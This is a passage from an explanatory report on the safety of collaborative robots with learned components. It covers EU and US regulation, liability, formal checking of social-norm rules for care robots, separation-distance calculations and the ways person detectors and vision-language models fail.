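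A company that sells its robot in February 2027 should therefore check whether ISO 10218 has been cited under the regulation before claiming the presumption. A new citation would still help little with a learned safety function, because the standard has no specific requirements for such functions. If the standards bodies fail to deliver a standard, the Commission may under certain conditions write "common specifications", which have the same legal effect.

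Without a harmonised standard, the manufacturer has to show for itself that its product complies. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises basing the risk assessment on current technical standards and, to limit liability, also on the state of science and technology. This is sensible advice for robots, because the stopping distances in ISO 10218 will be just as sound after 20 January as before, and a manufacturer who has measured them will still have good evidence.

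### Approving a machine that keeps learning

A conformity assessment compares a design with the requirements before the machine goes on sale. The sorting robot's classifier learns on the job, so the machine that works in the factory after a month differs from the one that the manufacturer assessed. The Machinery Regulation deals with later changes mainly through the concept of substantial modification. A change is substantial if it meets all of these conditions:

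1. It happens by physical or digital means after the machine has gone on sale or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It makes further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

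Suppose a factory installs software that makes the arm faster than its manufacturer planned, and then has to connect a second scanner to the safety controls. This change meets all four conditions, so the factory legally becomes the manufacturer. It must carry out a new conformity assessment, with a notified body if the category requires one, and declare on its sole responsibility that the machine complies. If the robot is part of a production line and the change affects only the robot's safety, these duties do not extend to the rest of the line.

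The threshold for a substantial change is high. If an operator teaches the robot to sort glass instead of plastic, broken glass is a new hazard. But the change is not substantial if a fixed screen is enough to protect the operator and the safety controls stay the same, even if the manufacturer did not foresee the robot sorting glass. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

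Learning fits the definition poorly. The manufacturer planned for the classifier to learn, so what it learns would usually fail the second condition. On this reading, the original manufacturer stays responsible for the results, which is consistent with its duty to assess how the machine will evolve. But a manufacturer that planned for the robot to learn colours could object that it never planned for a safety tracker to learn from an operator who habitually reaches under the arm. The definition does not make clear how specific a plan has to be, or who "carries out" a modification when an operator's everyday work supplies the training examples.

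The AI Act has a clearer rule for systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider set out in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A manufacturer could use this to define how much a system may change, for example by letting the tracker adapt to new clothing as long as its rate of missed hands on a fixed test stays below a limit. The Omnibus does not list this rule among those the Commission must carry over to machinery, although the required documentation should describe such planned changes.

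Under the AI Act's grace period, one unit lawfully sold before the high-risk rules start exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design does not change significantly. The delegated acts will determine whether the machinery rules contain a similar exemption. If they do, someone will have to decide whether months of learning count as a change of design.

The manufacturer of a sorting robot can avoid most of these questions by letting only the classifier learn and keeping everything that protects the operator fixed. This makes the robot somewhat less flexible, since a fixed tracker cannot adapt to new work clothes, but the component that the notified body assesses will not change afterwards.

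### Monitoring and incident reports

After the sale, the Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to test samples of its machines where the risk warrants it, and to keep a register of complaints and non-conforming machines if necessary. A manufacturer who has reason to believe that a machine does not comply must correct, withdraw or recall it immediately. If the machine also puts people at risk, the manufacturer must inform the national authorities immediately. This duty applies only to non-compliant machines, so an injury caused by a compliant robot does not trigger it. Authorities can request the technical documentation for at least ten years, including source code where they need it to check compliance.

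The AI Act's rules, which the delegated acts have to reflect, are stricter. They require a provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Near misses do not count as serious incidents. If the tracker overlooks a hand twenty times and the operator pulls it away each time, the provider's monitoring may pick up the pattern, but the incident rule does not require a report.

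Better reporting would help lawmakers too, because they use accident data to decide which machines need an outside assessment. A contractor studying accidents with high-risk machinery told the European Commission's expert group that national data were inconsistent and lacked detail, and that reporting methods differed. Members also wanted to know the root cause of each accident, specifically whether the machine was at fault. For a learning robot, answering that would require knowing what its software had learned by the day of the accident, which accident statistics are unlikely to record.

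### Liability after an accident

If the arm breaks the operator's finger by pinching it against a box, national law determines what the employer or its insurer owes. A claim against the manufacturer falls under the new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 if the robot reached the market or went into service after 9 December 2026. A robot sold in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive even if the accident happens in 2030.

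The operator has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive expressly treats software as a product, so the firm that wrote the skeleton tracker may be liable alongside the firm that built the robot.

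Courts have to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its provisions, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software, or a missing safety update, within their control. If a robot learns on the factory floor without any contact with its manufacturer, the parties will probably dispute whether the manufacturer had control.

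A factory that substantially modifies the robot outside the manufacturer's control is treated as its manufacturer. The directive's recitals mention continuous learning as one way a substantial modification can occur. For machinery, however, the directive uses the Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification, so that definition's uncertainties about learning also affect liability cases.

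The operator's case is much easier if the robot violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, because the court then presumes that the robot is defective and the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption. The presumption would clearly apply if an arm left its defined movement space and struck someone. A missing CE marking would not trigger it, and neither would departing from ISO 10218, because that standard is voluntary. A judge could still treat the standard's limits as evidence of the safety people may expect.

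The records of the robot's safety decisions could show what went wrong, and a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The injured person has three years to bring a claim from when they know of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the Machinery Regulation requires the records to be available for only one year. A careful manufacturer would keep them longer, and an injured operator would benefit from asking for them early.

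### The United States

American law requires no comparable assessment before a workplace robot goes on sale. Its workplace safety rules bind the employer, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces them in much of the country. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but some of its general standards apply, such as those on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance. Where no standard applies, the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that cause or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

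To prove a violation of the clause, OSHA has to show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that the employer had a feasible way to remove or reduce it. No federal law requires employers to follow ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American adoption of ISO 10218:2025. But OSHA can use a voluntary standard like this as evidence that the industry knew about a hazard and had a remedy, so an employer who ignores it takes a legal risk.

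Employers have to report a death to OSHA within 8 hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. These deadlines are much shorter than the AI Act's 15 days, but they apply to injuries, not software faults. The employer would not have to report the operator's broken finger if a clinic treated it the same afternoon. An injured American worker may also be able to sue the robot's manufacturer under state law, which differs from state to state.

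### Detailed rules and general duties

The two systems differ less than this comparison suggests. European employers also have a general duty, under a 1989 directive, to ensure their workers' safety in every aspect of the work, and OSHA's rules on machine guarding are fairly detailed. The main difference is how much each system requires before the robot reaches the factory.

The best argument for detailed rules is that people can check compliance before anyone gets hurt. A manufacturer, a notified body and a judge can all measure the same stopping distance, and a small integrator doesn't have to work out from first principles how hard a robot arm may press on a hand. Such rules work less well when the surroundings change. If a factory installs a skylight above the conveyor and afternoon glare blinds the tracker's camera, the robot still complies on paper, because the manufacturer assessed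 it for the lighting it could foresee. Rules are also slow to change. Fourteen years separate the two latest editions of ISO 10218, and the AI requirements for machinery may not apply until August 2028.

A general duty covers new hazards without having to be rewritten. An employer who notices that the tracker misses hands in the afternoon has to act that day, whatever the conformity assessment found in the spring. But the employer may not notice, and an American employer is responsible only for recognised hazards. An unusual failure of a learned component may go unrecognised until it injures someone. Regulators' general powers over road vehicles have the same weakness. American regulators investigated Waymo's driverless taxis for passing stopped school buses only after the taxis had done so.

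For a robot like CORAL, detailed rules seem best suited to limits that should hold whatever the software learns, such as the arm's speed, its force and the space it may enter. A general duty is better suited to the surroundings, and the employer is the one who can see them change. But the employer needs to know which surroundings the manufacturer had in mind. The Machinery Regulation already requires instructions that describe the robot's intended use and the precautions to take. "Use in normal lighting" would help little after the skylight goes in, whereas the employer could check the light at the conveyor against a stated minimum and maximum.

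## Social rules: turning unwritten expectations into requirements

People who work side by side follow many rules that aren't in any standard or law, and a robot arm can break them while staying within every speed and force limit. Coworkers keep some distance from each other, let whoever reached first take the part, and move in ways that others can anticipate. They don't watch each other more than the job requires or hover over a slower colleague with the next part in hand.

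Before an engineer can test whether a robot is considerate, somebody has to decide what considerate behaviour means for that robot in that place and write it down precisely enough to check.

### Why social rules are hard to state

The right behaviour depends on the task. A robot that helps people dress has to touch them, but someone eating lunch would not want the same arm that close behind them. Even a single gesture can be ambiguous. An operator whose hand rests above the conveyor may be about to take an object, or may be waiting for the robot arm to take it.

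Social rules also vary by culture. In the 1960s the anthropologist Edward Hall put personal distance, the space people keep when they talk to friends, at roughly 0.45 to 1.2 metres. He had observed mostly middle-class Americans and did not expect the figures to hold elsewhere. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, give an example from DAISY, a system that guides patients through triage in an emergency department. One of its rules is that it does not examine patients of a particular religion unless they want it to or there is a medical emergency. To follow this rule, DAISY needs a record of the patient's religion, which many patients would consider private.

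As the DAISY rule shows, social rules have exceptions, and those exceptions have exceptions. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, adopt the philosopher John Horty's argument that nobody has produced a satisfactory rule with all its exceptions built in. Such a rule would be too long to learn or use. They conclude that a set of social rules is always open to additions.

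People also disagree about the rules themselves. Adigun and colleagues note that operators bring different attitudes to the same robot, and that engineers often lack information about them before production starts. Townsend and colleagues hope discussion will settle some of these disagreements, but they note that it can also expose deeper ones and accept that people may have to live with some moral conflicts.

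### From principle to rule

Townsend and colleagues propose a method for writing such rules, which they call SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Users, carers, engineers, lawyers and ethicists work through it together in five stages:

1. They list the principles that matter for the robot, such as respect for a person's autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm.
2. They find a practical stand-in for each principle, match it to something the robot can do, and write a first rule. Asking for assent, for example, stands in for autonomy, and the robot can do it with speech recognition.
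3. They look for ways in which the rule could violate another principle.
4. They decide which principle matters more in that situation and add an exception.
5. They examine the extended rule for new problems and return to the third stage if they find any.

Their main example is a robot that helps people dress at home and can also open and close the curtains. The first rule, based on respect for autonomy, is that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. To protect privacy, the group adds an exception: if the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. On the next pass, the group notices that a refusal could badly upset the user, so it adds an exception to the exception, and the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed.

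The finished rule is more considerate than the first one but harder for the robot to follow. The first version needed only speech recognition, while the finished rule also needs software that can tell whether someone is undressed and whether they are highly distressed or merely annoyed. The camera that makes this possible creates its own privacy problem, so the method covers the robot's equipment as well as its behaviour. Townsend and colleagues point out that an infrared motion sensor is much less intrusive than a camera.

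Exceptions can also contain assumptions about the surroundings. Another of their rules has the robot close the curtains before dressing the user, unless the home is on the third floor or above. The exception assumes that no one can see in from that height, which would no longer be true if someone put up a tall building across the street.

Sinem Getir Yaman, Radu Calinescu and other members of the group have since designed a small formal language for these rules. It uses a few English words with fixed meanings. The last column shows how an engineer might use them for the sorting robot.

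| Word | Meaning | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| when | The event that triggers the rule | A hand appears over the belt |
| then | The required response | The arm holds still |
| within | The time limit | One second |
| unless | An exception, with or without a different response | The operator waves the arm on, so it continues |
| otherwise | A fallback if the response misses its deadline | The arm cuts its own power |

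The language separates events, which happen at a moment, from measures, such as whether the operator is waving, which the robot can read at any time. If several exceptions apply at once, the outermost one takes precedence, so the dressing robot opens the curtains for a user who is both undressed and highly distressed.

To write the rule in this form, the team has to decide something people normally leave open, such as how long the arm should wait. It can either choose a number or let each operator set one.

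### A fall and a fire

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, show what can go wrong with rules that look reasonable one by one. Their example is ALMI, a prototype home-care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Its developers chose the tasks together with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Two of its rules concern emergencies:

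- When the smoke alarm goes off, the robot calls emergency support within two minutes.
- When it finds a person on the floor, it calls emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent. In that case it must not call for four minutes.

Suppose the user falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off one minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by the third minute, but the fall rule forbids any call until the fourth. The robot has to break one of them. The same happens whenever the alarm sounds early enough for the whole two-minute window to fall inside the ban. (The paper gives the ban as four minutes in its list of rules and as three in its explanation, which changes the timing but not the problem.)

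Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban to one minute. Any ban shorter than the two minutes allowed after a smoke alarm would resolve the conflict, because it would always leave some time to call. The shorter ban still delays the call if the fire starts just after the fall. An exception for smoke would avoid that delay, and the paper's description of the running robot gives the smoke rule priority.

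Another fault in the fall rule is probably worse. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would treat them like someone who had refused help. The revised rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore now has to ask "Are you okay?" and use a learned component to recognise a response. If that component mistakes a groan for an answer, the ban applies to someone who urgently needs help.

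The revised rule still leaves a gap because it neither requires nor forbids a call once the minute is over. If a user refuses help and loses consciousness five minutes later, the rule does not require a call unless the robot registers the fall again as a new event.

Good rules don't guarantee that the robot's design follows them. In another of the paper's examples, engineers had let ALMI finish its current task before responding to an emergency. An automatic check of the design found a sequence of events in which the robot was fetching ingredients when the user fell, and took five minutes to call instead of four.

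### Finding conflicting and missing rules by logic

Nobody could find all such problems by reading, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of rules. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, use a program that searches for them. It treats a set of rules as the set of all histories the rules permit, where a history is a sequence of events and measures with their times. Written as L(Rules), this set allows exact definitions of several faults:

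- A rule conflicts with the others if no permitted history ever triggers it. "Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request" conflicts with "do not open them within 40 minutes of a request".
- A conflict is situational if it arises only after certain events, like the fall followed by the fire.
- A rule is redundant if removing it permits nothing new. If the robot must signal at each request and open the curtains within 20 minutes of signalling, a separate 30-minute limit adds nothing.
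- The rules are too restrictive for a purpose P if L(Rules) ∩ L(P) = ∅, meaning that no permitted history achieves the purpose.
- They are insufficient against an undesirable behaviour C if L(Rules) ∩ L(C) ≠ ∅, meaning that some permitted history contains it.

The program translates the rules into logical formulas and tests whether any history can satisfy them all. It displays such a history as an example if it finds one; otherwise, it produces a proof that none exists and uses the proof to highlight the clauses responsible. The method is deliberately incomplete for situational conflicts, since it looks only for cases in which one obligation directly blocks another.

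Feng and colleagues tried this on nine systems with 233 rules in total. Teams that included an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and engineers had already written the rules and reviewed them by hand. Each analysis took less than a minute on a laptop.

| System | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundant rules | Too restrictive | Undesirable behaviours allowed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
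| ALMI care robot | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Industrial collaborative robot | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Driver-attention system | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| All nine systems | 233 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 |

The detailed results add up to 68 genuine problems, although the abstract gives 62. More than half were gaps, and every system had at least one. The industrial robot's rules never contradicted each other, but they permitted six things that its team did not want. To fix its eight problems, the team added seven rules to the original twenty, refined one and deleted one. This is probably the most useful finding for a robot like CORAL, since a short list of rules can look complete just because none of them conflict.

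The figures have some limitations. The people who wrote the rules also co-authored the paper, though they worked separately from those who built the program. The search for gaps covers only behaviours that somebody has already listed as undesirable, so if nobody thinks of the arm reaching across a colleague's face, the program will not report it. Rules can also be consistent with one another and still lead to rude behaviour. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, a 2023 paper on compiling the rules for automated reasoning, shows that robots can apply such rules with standard logic software, but still describes an ethical review of the whole system as essential.

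### Help from language models

A logic program does not represent what the words in a rule mean. In their paper on language models, Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot that must mute its notifications when its battery is low and must also send the user a warning. The two rules plainly conflict, but the program does not detect the conflict because it treats "mute notifications" and "send warning" as unrelated symbols.

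They therefore asked GPT-4 to suggest how the events and measures relate to each other, for example that one excludes another or has to come first. It correctly identified the contradiction between muting and warning. Because language models make serious mistakes, a filter removes logical inconsistencies from the suggestions, and then people who know the application review what is left. Five stakeholders without a technical background took part in the evaluation.

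The main concern is plausible errors, which pass the filter because they contradict nothing. If the model produces a false contradiction, the program reports a conflict that doesn't exist, and someone wastes time investigating it. Wrongly ruling out a combination of conditions is more serious. For example, if the model's output rules out a user being both undressed and distressed, the program would no longer check the case for which the curtain rule needs its last exception. A single error rate would hide this difference, so an evaluation should count wrongly excluded situations separately.

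*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) gives the language model a safer role. A conventional checker finds the conflict, and the model only explains it in plain language to people who can't read the checker's output. A wrong explanation could still lead them to change the wrong rule, but the checker would find the conflict again on the next run.

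### Measuring social behaviour

Researchers need to check whether people are comfortable with the robot, because written rules don't show this. For robots that move among people, they can record the closest distance, the time the robot spends within someone's personal space, and how often people have to stop or step aside. When a person and a robot work together, researchers can time how long each waits for the other and count how often both reach for the same object. Questionnaires can cover what these measurements leave out, such as whether the person felt rushed.

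Any single measure can mislead. Suppose a robot drives past a standing person in a straight line, 0.8 metres away at the closest point, and the experimenters count the time it spends within 1.2 metres. The path inside that circle is 2√(1.2² − 0.8²) ≈ 1.8 metres long, which takes the robot 3 seconds at 0.6 metres per second but only 1.5 seconds at 1.2 metres per second. The faster robot therefore gets the better score, although most people would prefer the slower one. The closest distance is the same for both, so it doesn't distinguish them. An experimenter would also need to record speed and ask the person about the encounter.

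Engineers can also measure a robot's social behaviour by how often and by how much it breaks SLEEC rules, but this measure is only as good as the rules' description of that behaviour. Much of the research with people has concerned writing the rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which presents a later version of the checking program, includes a preliminary study of how well the tool worked for eight stakeholders and what they needed to write sound rules. This is useful evidence about the tool, but testing the robot's social behaviour would require people to interact with it, some with the rules switched on and some without, and a comparison of both the recordings and the participants' answers.

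### When requirements conflict

Social rules, standards and laws can also conflict with one another. Suppose the sorting robot's arm has stopped across the only way out of a narrow cell because the operator came too close. The distance rule requires the arm to stay still while the operator is within about half a metre. Then the fire alarm sounds. Workplace law generally requires employers to keep escape routes clear, and any colleague would step aside. Moving the arm would break the distance rule next to a person in a hurry, but keeping it still would trap the operator.

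This is a situational conflict in the logical check's terms. The program would find it if someone had written a rule about the exit and defined the arm's position as something the robot can read. Without the exit rule, the robot would appear fully compliant.

The simplest proposal for such cases is a fixed ranking, for example law first, then standards, then social rules. Everyone can then know beforehand what the robot will do, and an assessor can test it. In the narrow cell, the ranking would make the arm move. This may be right if there is smoke in the room, but in a fire drill it risks injury for no benefit. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the likely harm from each choice differs.

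Townsend and colleagues reject a fixed ranking of principles. They let stakeholders judge which principle matters most in a given context and grade the impact of each rule as high, moderate or low. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly describes exceptions as clauses that prioritize or limit a principle depending on the context.

The curtain example is weaker support for this view than it seems, because a fixed order of harm first, privacy second and autonomy third would produce the same behaviour in all three situations. However, somebody would still have to set a threshold for what counts as "highly" distressed. Without one, even slight distress would be enough to open the curtains on an undressed user.

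ALMI's rules are a better argument against ranking autonomy and protection from harm in a fixed order. When a responsive person on the floor refuses help, the robot respects the refusal for a minute, but when the smoke alarm sounds, it calls for help whether or not the person agrees. Autonomy outweighs protection in the first case but not in the second, so no fixed order produces both responses, and most people would probably want both.

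*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to address the problem of thresholds. A robot could then treat a user as somewhat distressed and weigh that against a partial loss of privacy. This avoids a sudden change of behaviour at an arbitrary point, but somebody still has to decide how much distress justifies a given loss of privacy, and the user may find the resulting behaviour harder to predict.

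The objection to weighing rules by context is that a robot arm should not improvise ethical decisions during a fire. The SLEEC method largely avoids this problem because people weigh the rules beforehand and the robot only follows the exceptions they wrote. The method does not resolve conflicts that nobody foresaw. Calinescu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to decide when a set of rules is complete enough to stop adding to it.

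For the narrow cell, removing the conflict is better than ranking the requirements. The integrator could mount the arm where it can't reach across the exit, or choose one that a person can push aside when it has stopped. Both are design changes, which ISO 12100 puts first.

### How a breach of manners can lead to injury

An arm that moves unexpectedly is unpleasant to work with, and becomes dangerous if it strikes the operator. Adigun and colleagues see this risk in a classifier that learns on the job, though they give no measurements. The experiment with the lights off provides evidence only of a change in the robot's behaviour, and did not record whether the operator was startled. A startled person may also be hurt without any contact from the robot, for instance by jerking a hand back against the edge of a box.

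A robot that follows social rules carries a different risk. After the arm has waited for the operator's hand a thousand times, the operator will probably stop checking whether it waits. Adigun and colleagues point out that operators have to trust the decisions of learned components with little or no objective feedback on how well those components perform in their own factory. They add that people's reliance on the robot can change over time, which can also change the situations the software has to recognise. An operator who reaches in earlier each week gradually presents the tracker with hand positions that were rare when its developers tested it. This mechanism is plausible, but they support it with reasoning, not accident data.

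Annoyed workers may resort to dangerous workarounds. A worker with a quota has a motive to get around a robot that keeps stopping, for example by approaching from the side that the scanner covers badly or by taping over a sensor. The slow baseline robot that Parma and colleagues simulated shows how frustrating a strict separation rule can be, but their simulation did not include a worker who could tamper with the scanner, so it can't measure how often people get around such a rule. An employer could find out by comparing how often the arm stops on different shifts, and should have the scanner inspected if one crew's robot hardly ever stops while the others stop every few minutes.

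## Why uncertainty weakens the guarantee

A safety distance applies to the actual positions of the operator and the arm, but the robot can act only on its estimates of those positions. In *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI*, Camilli, Felderer and colleagues (2021) traced the difficulty to "dynamic and uncertain environments". That phrase covers problems ranging from dim lighting to a rule written without the current case in mind, and these need different remedies.

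### Where uncertainty enters

Researchers classify such uncertainties in several ways. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) builds a taxonomy partly from surveys of practitioners who work with four robots. Its twelve dimensions include how long an uncertainty lasts, whether it spreads between components, and whether it comes from chance or from ignorance. More data reduce only the uncertainty that comes from ignorance. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which deals with robots that help people dress, instead traces hazards to their origins, such as the user's behaviour, the limits of the sensors and the state of the garment. This approach is more useful for a robot like CORAL because knowing a hazard's origin helps identify who could address it.

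A camera may fail to show the operator clearly. In dim light it needs a longer exposure, which blurs a moving hand and makes its outline hard to distinguish from the belt. The arm can also block the camera's view of the hand it has to avoid. Adigun and colleagues describe such conditions using domain features, measurable properties of the surroundings that affect what a learned component perceives. Their examples are illuminance, perhaps between 100 and 10,000 lux, the colour contrast between operator and background, and the camera's position.

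Even with a sharp image, the learned component has to infer what the operator is doing, and it may have to do so early. *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes an assembly test in which the robot started work when the user had completed 60 to 80% of a movement, which saves waiting time. But if a worker reaches for a part and changes their mind after that point, the arm is already responding to an action the worker won't complete.

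The operator's next movement is uncertain even if the software has identified the current one correctly. People stumble, flinch, or turn round when somebody calls them. *PRO-MIND* (2024) compares its method with a controller that slows the robot at short distances to keep the probability of a rapid involuntary movement at 15%. A slower robot startles people less often, but the designer still has to allow for a hand that moves suddenly towards it.

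The task and the workplace change too, often because of decisions unrelated to the robot. In a simulation by Adigun and colleagues, raising the conveyor belt's speed from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second led to a violation of the arm's safety zone. A production manager might make that change to finish an order on time. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) proposes a system that observes where people stand and walk, and distinguishes those working at the cell from those passing by. Zones configured this way fit the workplace as it was when observed. If somebody later moves a storage rack, people may take a different route past the arm.

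Finally, a requirement may be unclear in a case that nobody foresaw when writing it. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) quotes the definition of the protective separation distance, which runs from any moving hazardous part of the robot to any person in the shared workspace. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its distance rule on the same specification but measures from the tip of the arm, so the robot could follow the rule and still hit someone with its elbow. Even the original definition is unclear when an operator carries a metre of pipe. The distance could start at the operator's hand or at the end of the pipe, and an arm that hits the pipe may drive it into the operator. Better sensors would not settle this, because somebody has to decide what the requirement means.

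### One metre, recalculated

The speed limit from ISO 10218 shows how much a modest error can matter. With the values that Parma and colleagues used, the arm may approach a person one metre away at 0.565 metres per second. It needs 0.15 seconds to react and 0.565/2.5 = 0.226 seconds to brake, 0.376 seconds in total. During that time:

- The arm travels 0.565 × 0.15 + 0.565²/(2 × 2.5) = 0.15 m.
- The person walks 1.6 × 0.376 = 0.60 m.
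- The remaining gap is 1.00 − 0.15 − 0.60 = 0.25 m, exactly the required clearance.

In each of the next three cases, one assumption is wrong, but the arm starts at the same speed because the robot has not detected the error.

| Case | Arm's travel | Person's travel | Gap when the arm has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as assumed | 0.15 m | 0.60 m | 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.25 m |
| Person moves at 2.0 m/s | 0.15 m | 2.0 × 0.376 = 0.75 m | 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10 m |
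| Person is 0.3 m closer than measured | 0.15 m | 0.60 m | 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05 m |
| Robot notices the person 0.2 s late | 0.565 × 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.26 m | 1.6 × 0.576 = 0.92 m | 1.00 − 1.18 = −0.18 m |

A negative gap means that the two meet before the arm has stopped.

The faster walker does not touch the arm, but the arm breaks the requirement because less than 0.25 m remains. Two metres per second is a plausible speed, and Camilli and colleagues use it as the upper end of the range in their risk model for the sorting robot. Parma and colleagues intend the clearance to absorb errors in predicting the person's movement, and it did so here, but the walker used up most of it and left little for any other error.

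If the person is 0.3 m closer than measured, contact comes just before the arm stops. By then the arm has slowed to less than 0.1 m/s, so the person walks into a nearly stationary machine. Detecting the person 0.2 seconds late is worse, because the arm keeps its full speed for that extra time and is still moving at about 0.26 m/s, nearly half its original speed, at contact. Each tenth of a second of delay reduces the clearance by about 0.22 m because both the arm and the person keep moving, so a delay of 0.12 seconds uses up the whole clearance.

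Errors that are harmless separately can also add up. A walking speed of 2.0 m/s on its own leaves a gap of 0.10 m, and a delay of 0.1 seconds on its own leaves 0.03 m, but if both happen at once, the arm hits the person.

An integrator who expected a position error of 0.3 m could add it to the clearance, which would lower the speed limit at one metre from 0.565 to 0.25 m/s. The standard includes the term Z_d for this purpose, and *Safe physical HRI* attributes it to the measurement tolerance of the sensing system. A tolerance works for a laser scanner that is wrong by a few centimetres, but not for a tracker that loses the operator altogether, because the position error for an undetected person cannot be expressed as a distance.

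### Why proof is difficult

Engineers can prove a good deal about the part of the robot that limits its speed. Parma and colleagues use a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that keeps a moving system within a set of safe states. They derive it from the distance between the arm and the operator and the speeds of both. But the proof assumes that the measured distance is correct. If a tracker reports 1.0 m when the operator is 0.7 m away, the arm may hit the operator even though the proof is valid.

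To extend the proof to the tracker, engineers would need a specification of what the tracker has to do. "Find every person in the image" is not sufficient, because it does not define a person in terms of pixels. If engineers could write such a definition, they could program it directly instead of training a network on examples. They also cannot check every possible image. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 values from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images has more than two million digits.

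Camilli and colleagues therefore consider "correct by design" AI inherently infeasible and propose to gather evidence by running the system in simulation. This is a little overstated, since computer scientists can prove some limited properties of a network, such as that very slight changes to each pixel do not change its answer. But such a proof does not cover a new glove, which changes many pixels by a large amount.

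Domain features make the problem more manageable because an engineer can vary the light level and camera position without considering individual pixels. But the list of features includes only those that somebody thought of. Engineers who list only illuminance, contrast and belt speed will not test what happens when an operator wears a reflective vest.

### People that detectors miss

A learned component usually works best on inputs that resemble its training examples. Researchers measure a person detector by its recall, the share of people present that it finds, and its precision, the share of its detections that are people. Recall matters more for the operator's safety, because the arm may hit a person the detector misses, whereas a false detection stops the arm unnecessarily.

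*AegisBench* (2026) tests detectors that search for people from the air after disasters. Low light reduced recall to zero for three detectors with different designs, on both of its data sets. The paper calls this failure silent because the remaining detections are mostly accurate, so the output gives no sign that people were missed. People look much larger to a camera above a conveyor than to one on an aircraft, so recall may not fall to zero in a factory, but it would probably still fall while precision stays high. For *MobileOcc* (2025), a data set for mobile robots, researchers checked 300 images by hand and found this pattern at night. Most of the errors were missed people.

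The person's posture matters as well. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that pedestrian detectors' miss rates on street scenes differed by an average of 21.1 percentage points depending on whether lower-body joints were in view, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. The detectors were also more likely to miss people standing with their legs together. An operator standing still behind a conveyor fits both descriptions, although a detector trained on pictures of factory workers might perform better.

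Software that must recognise a worker's actions needs more of the body in view. *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* reports an accuracy of 77% with the face covered, about 11% below normal, but only 43% with the upper body covered and 30% with the whole body covered. The part a worker is assembling may be enough to hide the upper body.

Finding a person is also easier than judging whether the robot is about to hit them. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models saw moments from simulated episodes in which a robot and a person moved about indoors. In one task, they had to say whether the robot was safe, touching the surroundings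 or touching the person. In the other, they had to say whether a collision was imminent.

The best result on either task was a macro-F1 score of 56%, where 100% means no missed collisions and no false alarms. An expert looking at the same material reached 74%, so part of the difficulty lay in the images. On average, the models recognised only 39% of cases in which the robot had already touched the person. They also raised many false alarms. With all the camera views available, the expert gave a warning in 22% of the close but harmless encounters, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more than three times as often. An integrator could not use such a model as the only safeguard, and even if it were an additional safeguard, operators would soon ignore it because of the false alarms.

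### Robots that depend on a camera position

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The CORAL robot doesn't have one, but such a model would let an operator change the task by describing a new one. Developers often report success rates above 95% for these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

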